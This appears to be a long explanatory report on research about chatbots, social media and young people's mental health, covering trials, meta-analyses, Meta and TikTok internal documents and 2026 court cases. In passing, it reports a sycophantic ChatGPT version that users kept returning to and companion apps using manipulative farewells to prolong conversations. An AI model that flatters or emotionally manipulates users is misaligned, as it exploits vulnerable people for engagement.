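*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial with 296 first-year university students. For two weeks, they texted a supportive chatbot called Sam every day, texted a randomly chosen student, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did, but people showed less empathy in return, and Sam couldn't invite them to social events. The pairs of students had met briefly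 in person beforehand, which may have helped them, and few participants were very lonely at the start.

Taking chatbots away reduced loneliness even among people who mostly used them for practical tasks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People on the longer break also saw others in person more often, and did not work measurably less. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

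Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. The break did not measurably improve people's emotional state. Anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded the most dependent users. The trial is also evidence about chatbots in general rather than about training on user approval, since even a blunt assistant that answered questions about spreadsheets could displace the same conversations with a colleague.

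Surveys show how common AI companionship has become among young people, but not how it affects them. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, although about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

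Such a link could appear even if companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones try a companion, compared with 29% of the rest. Then 332 people use one, about the share Gallup found. Of those users, 30% are lonely, compared with 15% of non-users. Loneliness is twice as common among users only because lonely people were more likely to try a companion. A third factor, such as bullying or a move to a new school, could also lead to both loneliness and companion use.

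Other research suggests that some of this is happening. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* wrote of confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". KRDO, an American news station, describes a study in which feeling like a burden to others predicted dependent AI use among young people, while loneliness and number of friends barely did. Causation may run both ways. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) linked sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. That study was also correlational, but the trial by Zhao and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible.

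Severe dependence seems to affect a small share of users but a large number of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so that is 1.2 million people. The estimate is OpenAI's own and depends on what the company counts as a sign of attachment.

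### What developers say about engagement and advertising

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It often does show that, but people also returned to the version that flattered them, so return visits alone don't show whether a chatbot is useful or just hard to give up.

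After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also added reminders to take a break. Its safety researchers had thought of these after the MIT trial, but some staff considered the trial too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

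How a company earns money affects how much it gains from long conversations. Every reply uses computing power that the company must pay for, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee profits when people renew, not when they talk for longer. A company that sells advertising can show more adverts in a longer conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found adverts on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, and the first two had the highest rates of manipulative farewells. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such farewells, so adverts alone don't explain the pattern.

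The larger companies have moved in the same direction. Meta announced in October 2025 that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise posts and adverts. It said it would not base adverts on conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics. Loneliness, or a quarrel with a sister, doesn't obviously fall under any of these. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT with some American users. It said that adverts would not influence answers, that it would keep conversations private from advertisers, and that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

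Under those promises, a company could still use what someone has told its chatbot to choose adverts, without showing it to the advertiser. To advertise sleep remedies to insomniacs in a feed, a company would have to infer who they were from what they watched, but a chatbot user may have just typed that she can't sleep and why.

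## What the evidence shows about mental health

Many people fear that social media makes teenagers depressed and anxious. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) notes that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, as social media was spreading. In his book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for much of this rise. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) replied in *The great rewiring*, a review of the book for *Nature*, that his claim is not supported by science and might distract people from the real causes.

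In a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch distinguish whether social media harms the teenagers who use it heavily from whether its spread caused the rise in teenage depression, which they accept is harder to prove. Social media could harm many of its users without being the main cause of a national trend. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *Executive summary*, raise a difficulty with blaming the trend on social media alone. Outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there.

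### Is the correlation small?

Researchers can analyse surveys of teenagers in many different ways. Orben used three surveys of 355,358 British and American teenagers in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter whose results she also published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019. The British survey had twelve questions about mood and five about technology. A researcher could average any combination of the mood questions, which gives 4,095 measures of mood, and compare each measure with any of the technology questions. That makes 20,475 possible analyses, some of which will look alarming by chance.

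Orben used specification curve analysis, in which a researcher lists every defensible analysis, runs them all and reports all the results. Teenagers who used more technology had lower well-being, but their technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Orben judged the effects "probably too small to warrant policy change".

Haidt and Rausch object that this result combines things that researchers should study separately. One of the American surveys, for example, asked a single question about hours spent on games, texting, YouTube and social media. They cite a reanalysis that used the same three surveys but separated social media from other technology and girls from boys. Among girls, the typical association between social media and mental health was between −0.11 and −0.24. At −0.24, girls whose use is one standard deviation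 higher score, on average, 0.24 standard deviations lower on mental health.

The two sides also adjusted for different background factors. Orben's analysis adjusted for how close teenagers were to their parents. If a bad relationship with her parents makes a girl unhappy and drives her to Instagram, an analysis that ignores the relationship will wrongly attribute her unhappiness to Instagram. But if Instagram damages the relationship, adjusting for it hides part of the harm. The reanalysis left out factors that social media might affect. A survey taken at one moment can't show which choice is right.

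A similar dispute surrounds a 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues. It found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. The overall measure included social well-being, so the average could be near zero even if some users feel both more anxious and closer to their friends.

Part of the disagreement is only about how to describe the numbers. A study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, which Haidt and Rausch cite, found that those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. That sounds far worse than 0.4% of the variation, but the data come from one of the surveys that Orben analysed. If 20 of 100 heavy users and 90 of 900 other teenagers are depressed, heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed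 (20% compared with 10%). But heavy use explains only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed, because 90 of the 110 depressed teenagers are not heavy users and 80 of the 100 heavy users are not depressed.

A small correlation between social media use and poor mental health is a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because it can correspond to a doubled risk, which would matter a great deal if social media caused it. The doubled risk alone does not show that it did.

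Poor measurement adds to the uncertainty. In *Discussion*, the closing chapter of her thesis, Orben reports that different measures of teenagers' technology use agreed poorly with each other, and that the most negative correlations came from measures that relied on memory. Unhappy teenagers might remember spending more time on technology than they did.

### Which comes first

Long-term studies follow the same people to see whether heavy social media use comes before or after depression. Odgers argued that the links researchers find over time reflect young people with existing problems using social media more, or differently. The After Babel article *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* calls this hypothesis "reverse predictability".

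Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cited don't support her claim. They point to a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. In a second large American study, increases in use predicted later increases in depression, while earlier symptoms did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch accept that some studies have found effects in both directions.

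These results count against the claim that depression leads to social media use but not the reverse, but they don't prove that social media causes depression. A girl whose classmates start bullying her at 12 may spend more time online at 13 and become depressed at 14, both because of the bullying. Following individuals over time doesn't rule this out, and it was among the methods that gave wrong results when Allcott and colleagues tried them on data from their own experiment.

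Hours of use may also be the wrong measure. *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act* (Pałka and Ilczuk, 2026) cites an estimate that about 7% of adolescents across 29 countries meet clinical criteria for problematic use. Heavy use is far more common, with American teenagers averaging roughly five hours a day on social media. If compulsive use causes most of the harm, studies that count hours will find only a weak link between use and poor mental health, because they mix a small compulsive group with many heavy users who are content.

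Questionnaires about compulsive use may overstate its correlation with depression. The criteria that Pałka and Ilczuk list include using social media to change one's mood and feeling withdrawal symptoms without it, and someone who is already depressed is likely to score higher on such questions. A long-term study could separate compulsive use from depression by logging hours automatically, recording how often people break limits they have set themselves, and testing which of these measures predicts later depression among people who started with similar mental health.

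### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

In a natural experiment, events expose some people to a possible cause before others, for reasons that ideally have nothing to do with their health. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health. They compared changes over the same period:

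effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change at colleges still waiting

If an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 in the first group of colleges and by 0.02 in the second, the estimated effect would be 0.08. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of any fixed difference between colleges, such as harder courses, and of anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession.

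Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations. The researchers equate this with a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%, or with about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The effect was largest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. These students also reported more depression diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use.

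The calculation assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at both groups of colleges. Dean Eckles, who had previously worked for Facebook, doubted this in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023). Facebook began with elite universities and reached community colleges much later. Students at the first colleges to get Facebook already had worse mental health than students at the last, by about as much as the whole estimated effect. Groups that started so far apart might also have changed at different rates.

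The result also depends on including both of those groups. Without the first, the estimate falls to 0.059, with a plausible range from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low, because its students had used Facebook the longest and the effect may grow with time. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids the assumption that Eckles questioned. The study is reasonable evidence of harm, but the exact size of that harm is uncertain.

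Facebook had no feed of content at the time, so ranking can't explain the result. Braghieri and colleagues think it arose because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, were poorer, or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people posted. Unfavourable comparisons can hurt people without a profile-based feed, though such a feed could make them more frequent or more painful.

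Other natural experiments use the arrival of fast internet. Haidt and Rausch describe studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health afterwards, especially among young people. The Italian and Spanish studies found more diagnoses of mental disorders in places that gained fast connections, which is stronger evidence than a survey of moods. One American study found improvements instead, attributed mainly to a stronger local economy. But fast internet also brings games, films, pornography and online shopping, so these studies are even weaker evidence about the effects of any particular feed.

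### Paying people to stay away

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing colleges as different as Harvard and a community college. In a smaller experiment published in 2020, some of the researchers who ran the large 2020 election experiment paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month. They found that leaving improved well-being, with larger gains among people who had felt worse at the start. According to Allcott and colleagues, the election experiment had about 20 times as many participants.

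In the later experiment, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform on a typical day after their first week away, compared with 15 to 20% of those paid to stay off for six weeks. Being offered the longer break from Facebook improved the emotional index by about 0.052 standard deviations. Because some people broke the agreement, the offer cut use by only 87% as much as complete abstention would have. The researchers adjusted for this and estimated that staying away completely improved the index by 0.052 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.060 standard deviations.

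An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile only to about the 52nd. If 1,000 people were ranked by how good they feel and their scores followed a bell curve, they would be most tightly packed near the middle, where a step of one hundredth of a standard deviation passes about four people. A step of 0.06 would therefore take someone in the middle from feeling better than 500 of the others to feeling better than about 524.

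The improvement from leaving Facebook was clearest for happiness, at 0.064 standard deviations. It was 0.039 for depression and 0.028 for anxiety, though the anxiety result could have arisen by chance. The gains also seemed to be larger among people over 35 than among younger adults, which doesn't fit the usual view that younger people are more at risk, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

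In one experiment, leaving Facebook reduced people's total time on phone apps by only about 9 minutes a day, because they switched to apps such as TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The experiment therefore mostly compared one set of apps with another, and may have missed harms common to both.

### What the other trials add

Several recent meta-analyses combine trials in which people cut down on social media or gave it up. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found no clear benefit. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined 32 and found a small benefit. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026) combined 35 and found improvements in depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. The table gives effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers for improvements.

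| Evidence | People | Outcome | Effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | not given here | Mixed | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 | Well-being, broadly defined | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 | Depression | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook | 17,802 | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.06 | about 0.03 to 0.09 |

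Haidt and Rausch argue that Ferguson's average combines breaks of a day or two, which can cause something like withdrawal, with longer breaks that help. In a reanalysis of his data, breaks shorter than a week worsened mental health by 0.175, while longer ones improved it by 0.156. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by length. In the 2026 meta-analysis, longer breaks reduced depression more, although results varied widely between trials.

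The large election experiment found a much smaller effect than the meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026, which have too few participants to have included it. One possible reason is that small trials tend to produce statistically significant results only when they happen to find large effects, and journals may be more willing to publish those results. One trial of 140 people reported an improvement of 0.47. Another possible reason is that the trials test different things. People who give up all social media can't replace Facebook with TikTok, so giving up all of it may really have a larger effect.

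The 32 trials that Burnell and colleagues combined studied college students or adults, not younger teenagers. The participants' average age was 23, and 70% were female. Haidt and Rausch therefore go too far when they conclude from such trials that cutting down on social media improves adolescents' mental health. A trial in adolescents could test the claim directly. In January 2026, researchers in Bradford and Cambridge announced a six-week trial that would limit social media for some of 4,000 secondary school pupils, according to net.wars' *In search of causality* (2026).

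Experts may disagree partly because they read different sources. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports reached different conclusions, and fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### What a small average can hide

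An average improvement of 0.06 is compatible with very different effects on individuals:

| What happens when 100 people leave | Average change |
|---|---|
| All 100 improve by 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 6 improve by 1, and 94 stay the same | 0.06 |
| 12 improve by 1, 6 get worse by 1, and 82 stay the same | 0.06 |

The same average effect could mean that social media is a minor nuisance to everyone, that it seriously harms a few people, or that it harms some and supports others, in which case a ban would hurt people who depend on it. Researchers can't tell which is true from the average alone. A critic who assumes serious harm to a few people has no more evidence than a company that assumes a minor nuisance to everyone.

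Severe harm to a minority of users is easier to detect than slight harm to everyone, provided researchers can identify the vulnerable users in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups. For an average effect of 0.05, that is about 6,300 per group. But if the whole effect falls on a tenth of users, the effect on them is 0.5, and a trial of those users alone needs only about 63 per group.

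Results so far are mixed on whether social media affects vulnerable people more. Braghieri and colleagues found larger effects among students at higher risk of mental illness, and the smaller Facebook experiment found larger gains among unhappier people. The much larger election experiment found no significant difference between people who started out feeling better and worse. The 2025 trial *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* recruited 220 young people who were already distressed. Haidt and Rausch report that those who cut down to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious and slept better than the rest. Since everyone in the trial was distressed, it can't show whether distressed people benefit more than others.

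Haidt and Rausch also calculate what a small average improvement could mean for a whole population. They use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. On a bell curve, about 77 people in 1,000 score below 41. If everyone improved by 0.22 standard deviations, about 50 would, a fall of roughly a third. The same calculation with the election experiment's 0.06 gives about 68, a fall of about a ninth. Both figures assume that everyone improves equally and that the effects of a short break last. If the people near the threshold gain nothing, the number below it won't change.

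Some harms are too rare to show up in an average. If the mental health of 2 people in 20,000 fell by a catastrophic three standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.0003 standard deviations. A British government report led by Orben, *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones*, therefore separates average effects from severe harms to individual children, such as sexual exploitation and premature death. Investigators can establish those harms case by case, from messages, medical records and what a platform showed the child. Such cases can occur even when a trial finds a tiny average effect, so they don't show that the average child is worse off.

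### Why trials can miss harm or exaggerate it

Participants in deactivation studies know whether they have given up social media, and many have read that social media is bad for them. They may feel better because they expect to, or say they do because they think the researchers want that result. Meta dismissed its own unpublished deactivation study partly for these reasons. Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having the comparison group deactivate for a week, so that everyone believed they were in a study about leaving social media, though participants still knew how long they had been away.

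Most trials also rely on a few questions about feelings rather than a diagnosis, and most last less than a month. That is too short to undo years of lost sleep or to show whether an early improvement fades. Haidt and Rausch think adolescence makes the short length of trials an especially serious limitation. They cite research in which the link between use and poor mental health was strongest for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. That research is correlational, but a month-long trial with adults can't rule out lasting damage to 12-year-olds.

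Removing one person from a network may also have quite different effects from removing everyone. Suppose a girl who leaves Instagram alone gains 0.05 standard deviations because she compares herself with others less, but loses 0.04 because she misses her friends' plans, for a net gain of 0.01. If her whole year group leaves, her friends have to make plans elsewhere, so she keeps the 0.05 and may gain more from evenings together. A trial that removed scattered individuals would show almost no benefit, even though the group would gain much more by leaving together. Bursztyn and colleagues' students, who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok together, seem to have expected something like this.

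Braghieri and colleagues' study includes such group effects because Facebook reached whole colleges at once. Its estimate is about 40% larger than the election experiment's, but the difference could equally come from the students' age or from changes in Facebook. Group effects could also make leaving harmful for some people. A boy whose only close friends are online might lose them if everyone had to leave. To test whether group effects help or harm, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools or year groups to leave or stay, then compare them.

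### Separating optimisation from social media

Almost none of this evidence isolates the effects of profiling or engagement optimisation. Surveys measure hours on social media or on screens in general, research on Facebook's arrival at colleges covers a period before it had a ranked feed, and deactivation studies remove the whole platform. Deactivation studies may understate the harm of optimisation, since people who leave one optimised feed often move to another.

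Evidence about what feeds show people is more relevant but doesn't measure health. Pałka and Ilczuk describe research by Amnesty International in which TikTok gave users large amounts of sad content after they had shown interest in it once. This suggests that profiling can concentrate distressing material on particular people. Finding out whether the material makes them ill would require knowing how they would have felt with a different feed.

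Experiments that change the feed come closest to testing whether this kind of optimisation affects mental health. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X found no significant effect on well-being, but the result is weak evidence about teenagers, rare harms or TikTok. Its chronological feed removed both the user profile and the goal of engagement, so the experiment couldn't have separated their effects.

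A better experiment would keep everyone on the same app, with the same friends, posts, notifications and autoplay settings, and randomly give each person one of four feeds:

| | Ranked by predicted engagement | Ranked by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions use the person's profile | Feed A | Feed B |
| Predictions are the same for everyone | Feed C | Feed D |

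Comparing a platform that uses profiles to pursue engagement with one that pursues engagement without profiles would show what profiling adds. To measure what the pursuit of engagement adds, the first platform could be compared with one that uses profiles but doesn't pursue engagement. If people did worse only on the first platform, neither the profile nor the goal would be harmful alone, and changing either would help.

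Participants would consent without learning which feed they had, to reduce the effect of their expectations. The experiment would need to last at least several months, and would measure sleep, failed attempts to stop and symptoms of depression as well as time spent. The researchers would decide in advance which vulnerable groups to examine. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 0.05 between any two feeds would take about 6,300 people on each, or 25,000 in total. A second version could assign whole schools to feeds, to capture how friends affect one another.

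Teenagers would be the most important group to study and the hardest to study ethically. Researchers could not justify giving a distressed 14-year-old a more aggressive feed to see whether she got worse. But many teenagers already have something like Feed A, so researchers could randomly move some of them to the other three feeds, monitor everyone for signs of serious distress, and stop the trial early if one feed proved clearly worse.

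## What company documents and court cases have established

Outside researchers have yet to run an experiment that separates the effects of profiling from those of optimising for engagement, but the platforms have studied their own users for years, and leaks and lawsuits have made some of that research public. An internal slide is good evidence of what staff measured or believed when they wrote it. In a complaint, one side's lawyers set out what they hope to prove, often using the most damaging lines they could find. A verdict settles a dispute under a particular law, but parties who settle usually do so before a judge or jury has decided who was right.

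### Instagram and teenage girls

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), had copied before she left the company. They included the files on "meaningful social interactions" and research on teenagers who used Instagram. On one slide from 2019, researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

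Facebook replied that the slide was badly worded, because the figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. If 40 of 100 girls were unhappy with their bodies, for example, a third would be about 13 girls, not 33. The company added that the survey had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. On the other 11, girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram made it better than worse.

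The correction was fair, but the reassurance was no stronger than the original claim, because both relied on girls' own accounts of how Instagram affected them. A girl can't know how she would have felt that year without Instagram, even if she knows that she felt worse after half an hour of looking at swimwear photographs.

### The study Meta did not publish

In 2020, Meta researchers also worked with the survey company Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury. Reuters reported in November 2025, from a newly unsealed court filing, that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project without publishing the results.

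Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta alleged that it had buried proof of harm. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the research because the method was flawed. Some staff disagreed at the time, and one compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Project Mercury adds little to what published deactivation trials have found about mental health, because it lasted a week and participants knew they had left Facebook. It reveals more about Meta's candour, since the company could have published the result along with any doubts it had about the method.

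In the same filing, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had published only the figure for severe cases from Cheng and colleagues' survey, which put problematic use of Facebook at 3.1%. They said the company's researchers had found that another 55% of users had a mild problem. A "mild" problem may be no more than occasionally staying on too long, so 58% would be a poor estimate of compulsive use, but readers could have judged that for themselves if they had seen both figures.

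### Documents from the New Mexico trial

More of Meta's research came out in a case brought by the state of New Mexico, when Judge Bryan Biedscheid quoted it in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In an August 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use", Meta staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use. They also found that 7.4% used it at hours when it was probably replacing sleep. The same share of the 195,453 people aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in New Mexico in March 2024 would be about 14,000 teenagers.

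The 18.3% figure is much higher than Cheng and colleagues' 3.1%, partly because it counts teenagers' patterns of behaviour instead of reports of serious harm. The judge cited "Late Night Use" as one of Meta's own trial exhibits, which weakens Meta's frequent objection that its opponents quote its research selectively.

In May 2020, staff summarised nearly 80 of the company's studies of teenagers in a presentation called "Teen Fundamentals". They described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and warned that the pull of novelty and reward made teenagers very vulnerable. One graphic had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". Witnesses described a 2018 report in which staff called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like".

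These documents are strong evidence that people at Meta knew the risks. They don't show how much harm followed, or that the people who chose each feature had read the research. Staff wrote directly about optimisation in June 2023, when they said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", which suggests that predicted engagement influenced teenagers' feeds more than adults'.

The clearest link between profiling and harm in the case is that Meta's system recommended teenagers' accounts to "groomers", adults who seek out children to exploit. This harm has little to do with compulsive use. In a June 2019 test, Meta staff found that the system recommended similar accounts to people who followed children's accounts. Of the accounts it recommended to groomers, 26% belonged to teenagers. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that the product is good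 at connecting people with their interests, and that "if your interest is little girls", it will connect you with little girls.

The ranking system needed only an implicit profile, which it learned from the accounts these adults followed. Researchers can see the harmful recommendation, so they don't need an experiment to find out whether the ranking system produced it. But to know how many children came to harm through such recommendations, they would need to trace what happened afterwards.

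### What TikTok wrote about habits

Kentucky was one of more than a dozen states that sued TikTok in October 2024. The state's lawyers failed to redact parts of the complaint properly, so reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read passages about TikTok's internal research. According to the complaint, TikTok had determined that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. The state added that this could take under 35 minutes, after which an average user was "likely to become addicted".

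The 35 minutes comes from assuming that every video lasts eight seconds, since 260 × 8 seconds is just under 35 minutes. At the median length of 23 seconds in the viewing histories described earlier, 260 full videos would take about 100 minutes. The users who donated those histories saw an average of 332 videos a day, so by the state's reasoning a typical user would be addicted within a day. More plausibly, 260 videos was the point after which new users tended to come back. The state chose the word "addicted" to describe this, though TikTok evidently did study how habits form.

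The complaint also described a test of TikTok's tool for limiting teenagers' screen time, which reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. By comparison, the limits in the "Digital Addiction" experiment cut adults' use of six apps by 22 minutes a day. According to the complaint, TikTok had planned to judge its tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Outsiders can't tell how much the context would change without seeing the full documents, but it probably wouldn't make the tool look effective unless TikTok later strengthened it.

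### What the courts decided in 2026

| Date | Case | Result | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico v. Meta, jury | $375 million penalty | Meta broke a consumer protection law |
| 25 March | K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, jury | $6 million damages | The companies' negligence harmed one user |
| June | States v. Meta, federal judge | Claims could go to trial | Important facts were in dispute |
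| 6 August | New Mexico v. Meta, judge | $567 million fund | Meta's platforms are a public nuisance |
| 26 August | States v. Meta, settlement | Up to $17.1 billion | Nothing about liability |

K.G.M., a Californian woman, was 20 when her case came to trial in Los Angeles. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that their design had made her use them compulsively and worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled before the trial. Meta argued that her difficulties came from her family life, and YouTube said it was a streaming service, not social media.

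The jury found that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which made their shares of the damages $4.2 million and $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal. The case was a test for thousands of similar suits, but the verdict doesn't bind the juries in those suits, and other plaintiffs may have used different apps for different reasons.

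The New Mexico jury based its $375 million penalty against Meta on how many young people the company misled, not on how many became ill, which is a narrower question than many headlines implied. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that jurors had decided Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health. But the judge had told jurors to determine the number of violations by counting people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each. According to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal.

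### How the judge reached his finding on mental health

After a second trial, held without a jury, Biedscheid found that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause". He therefore ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. He reasoned that the harm had spread beyond Meta's users to schools, hospitals and the police. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan calls public nuisance a first-of-its-kind theory of liability for a platform.

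Much of the numerical evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's pupils. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media, and that these children made up a tenth of everyone that age. The two figures imply that nearly half of the age group had such a concern, so the category must be broad. The share he attributed to social media was 26% for symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among younger pupils.

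Figures like these are called attributable fractions. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 pupils use social media heavily and 30% of them are depressed, compared with 20% of the other 500. That makes 250 depressed pupils. If the heavy users had the same rate as the others, there would be 200. The fraction attributable to social media is therefore 50 out of 250, or 20%, but only if social media causes the whole difference between the groups. If bullying explains half the difference, the fraction falls to 10%, and if loneliness explains the rest, it falls to zero.

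Ward adjusted for the other causes the survey recorded and also drew on published studies, but a single survey can't rule out unrecorded causes or show which came first. His figure of 26% is also more than twice the fall of about 11% that the large election experiment would imply, although that experiment studied adults who gave up a single platform.

Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. The judge called their approach too restrictive, remarked that none of them regularly treated patients, and preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together. One of those witnesses, the psychologist Jean Twenge, testified that most long-term studies find that social media use leads to depression. Researchers still dispute what such studies can prove, as the previous section described.

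Ward's numbers are also for social media in general. YouTube and TikTok each had more daily teenage users than Instagram, according to a 2024 survey the judge cited. The judge singled out Instagram because head teachers and state officials had told him it caused the most trouble in schools. On optimisation, he concluded that even without Ward's percentages, it was "highly probable" that features which display popularity and encourage use at all hours would increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. The conclusion is reasonable, but he inferred it from internal documents, expert testimony and official health warnings, not from an experiment on these features.

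### Why a verdict is not a scientific finding

Courts and scientists mean different things by "cause". Under the instruction that Biedscheid followed, a cause need not be the only explanation for a harm, as long as it is "reasonably connected as a significant link". He also applied the rule that a defendant is responsible for harm even if the victim was already vulnerable, so Meta could not avoid liability by showing that poverty and violence had made New Mexico's children vulnerable. These are sensible rules for deciding who should pay, but they can't be used to estimate how much healthier the children would be if Instagram closed.

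Civil courts also need less certainty than scientists do. The party with the burden of proof generally wins if its account is more likely than not. A judge who thought it 60% likely that a platform had contributed to a crisis would have to rule against the company, whereas a scientist with the same evidence could call the question open and ask for a bigger trial. In California, only nine of the twelve jurors in a civil case need to agree. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, reported that the New Mexico jury deliberated for less than a day after a trial of nearly seven weeks.

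The K.G.M. jurors had to decide what happened to one woman, so their verdict is weak evidence about the typical user. For the same reason, a verdict for Meta would not have shown that Instagram is safe. Court cases still help science by forcing companies to hand over data and letting opposing lawyers question the people who collected it.

### What the judge refused to change

Meta argued that a court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and clean up, but can't close it or take over its production. Judge Biedscheid agreed and based his approach to remedies on this comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, posts and adverts as its products, and the harm to children as the pollution.

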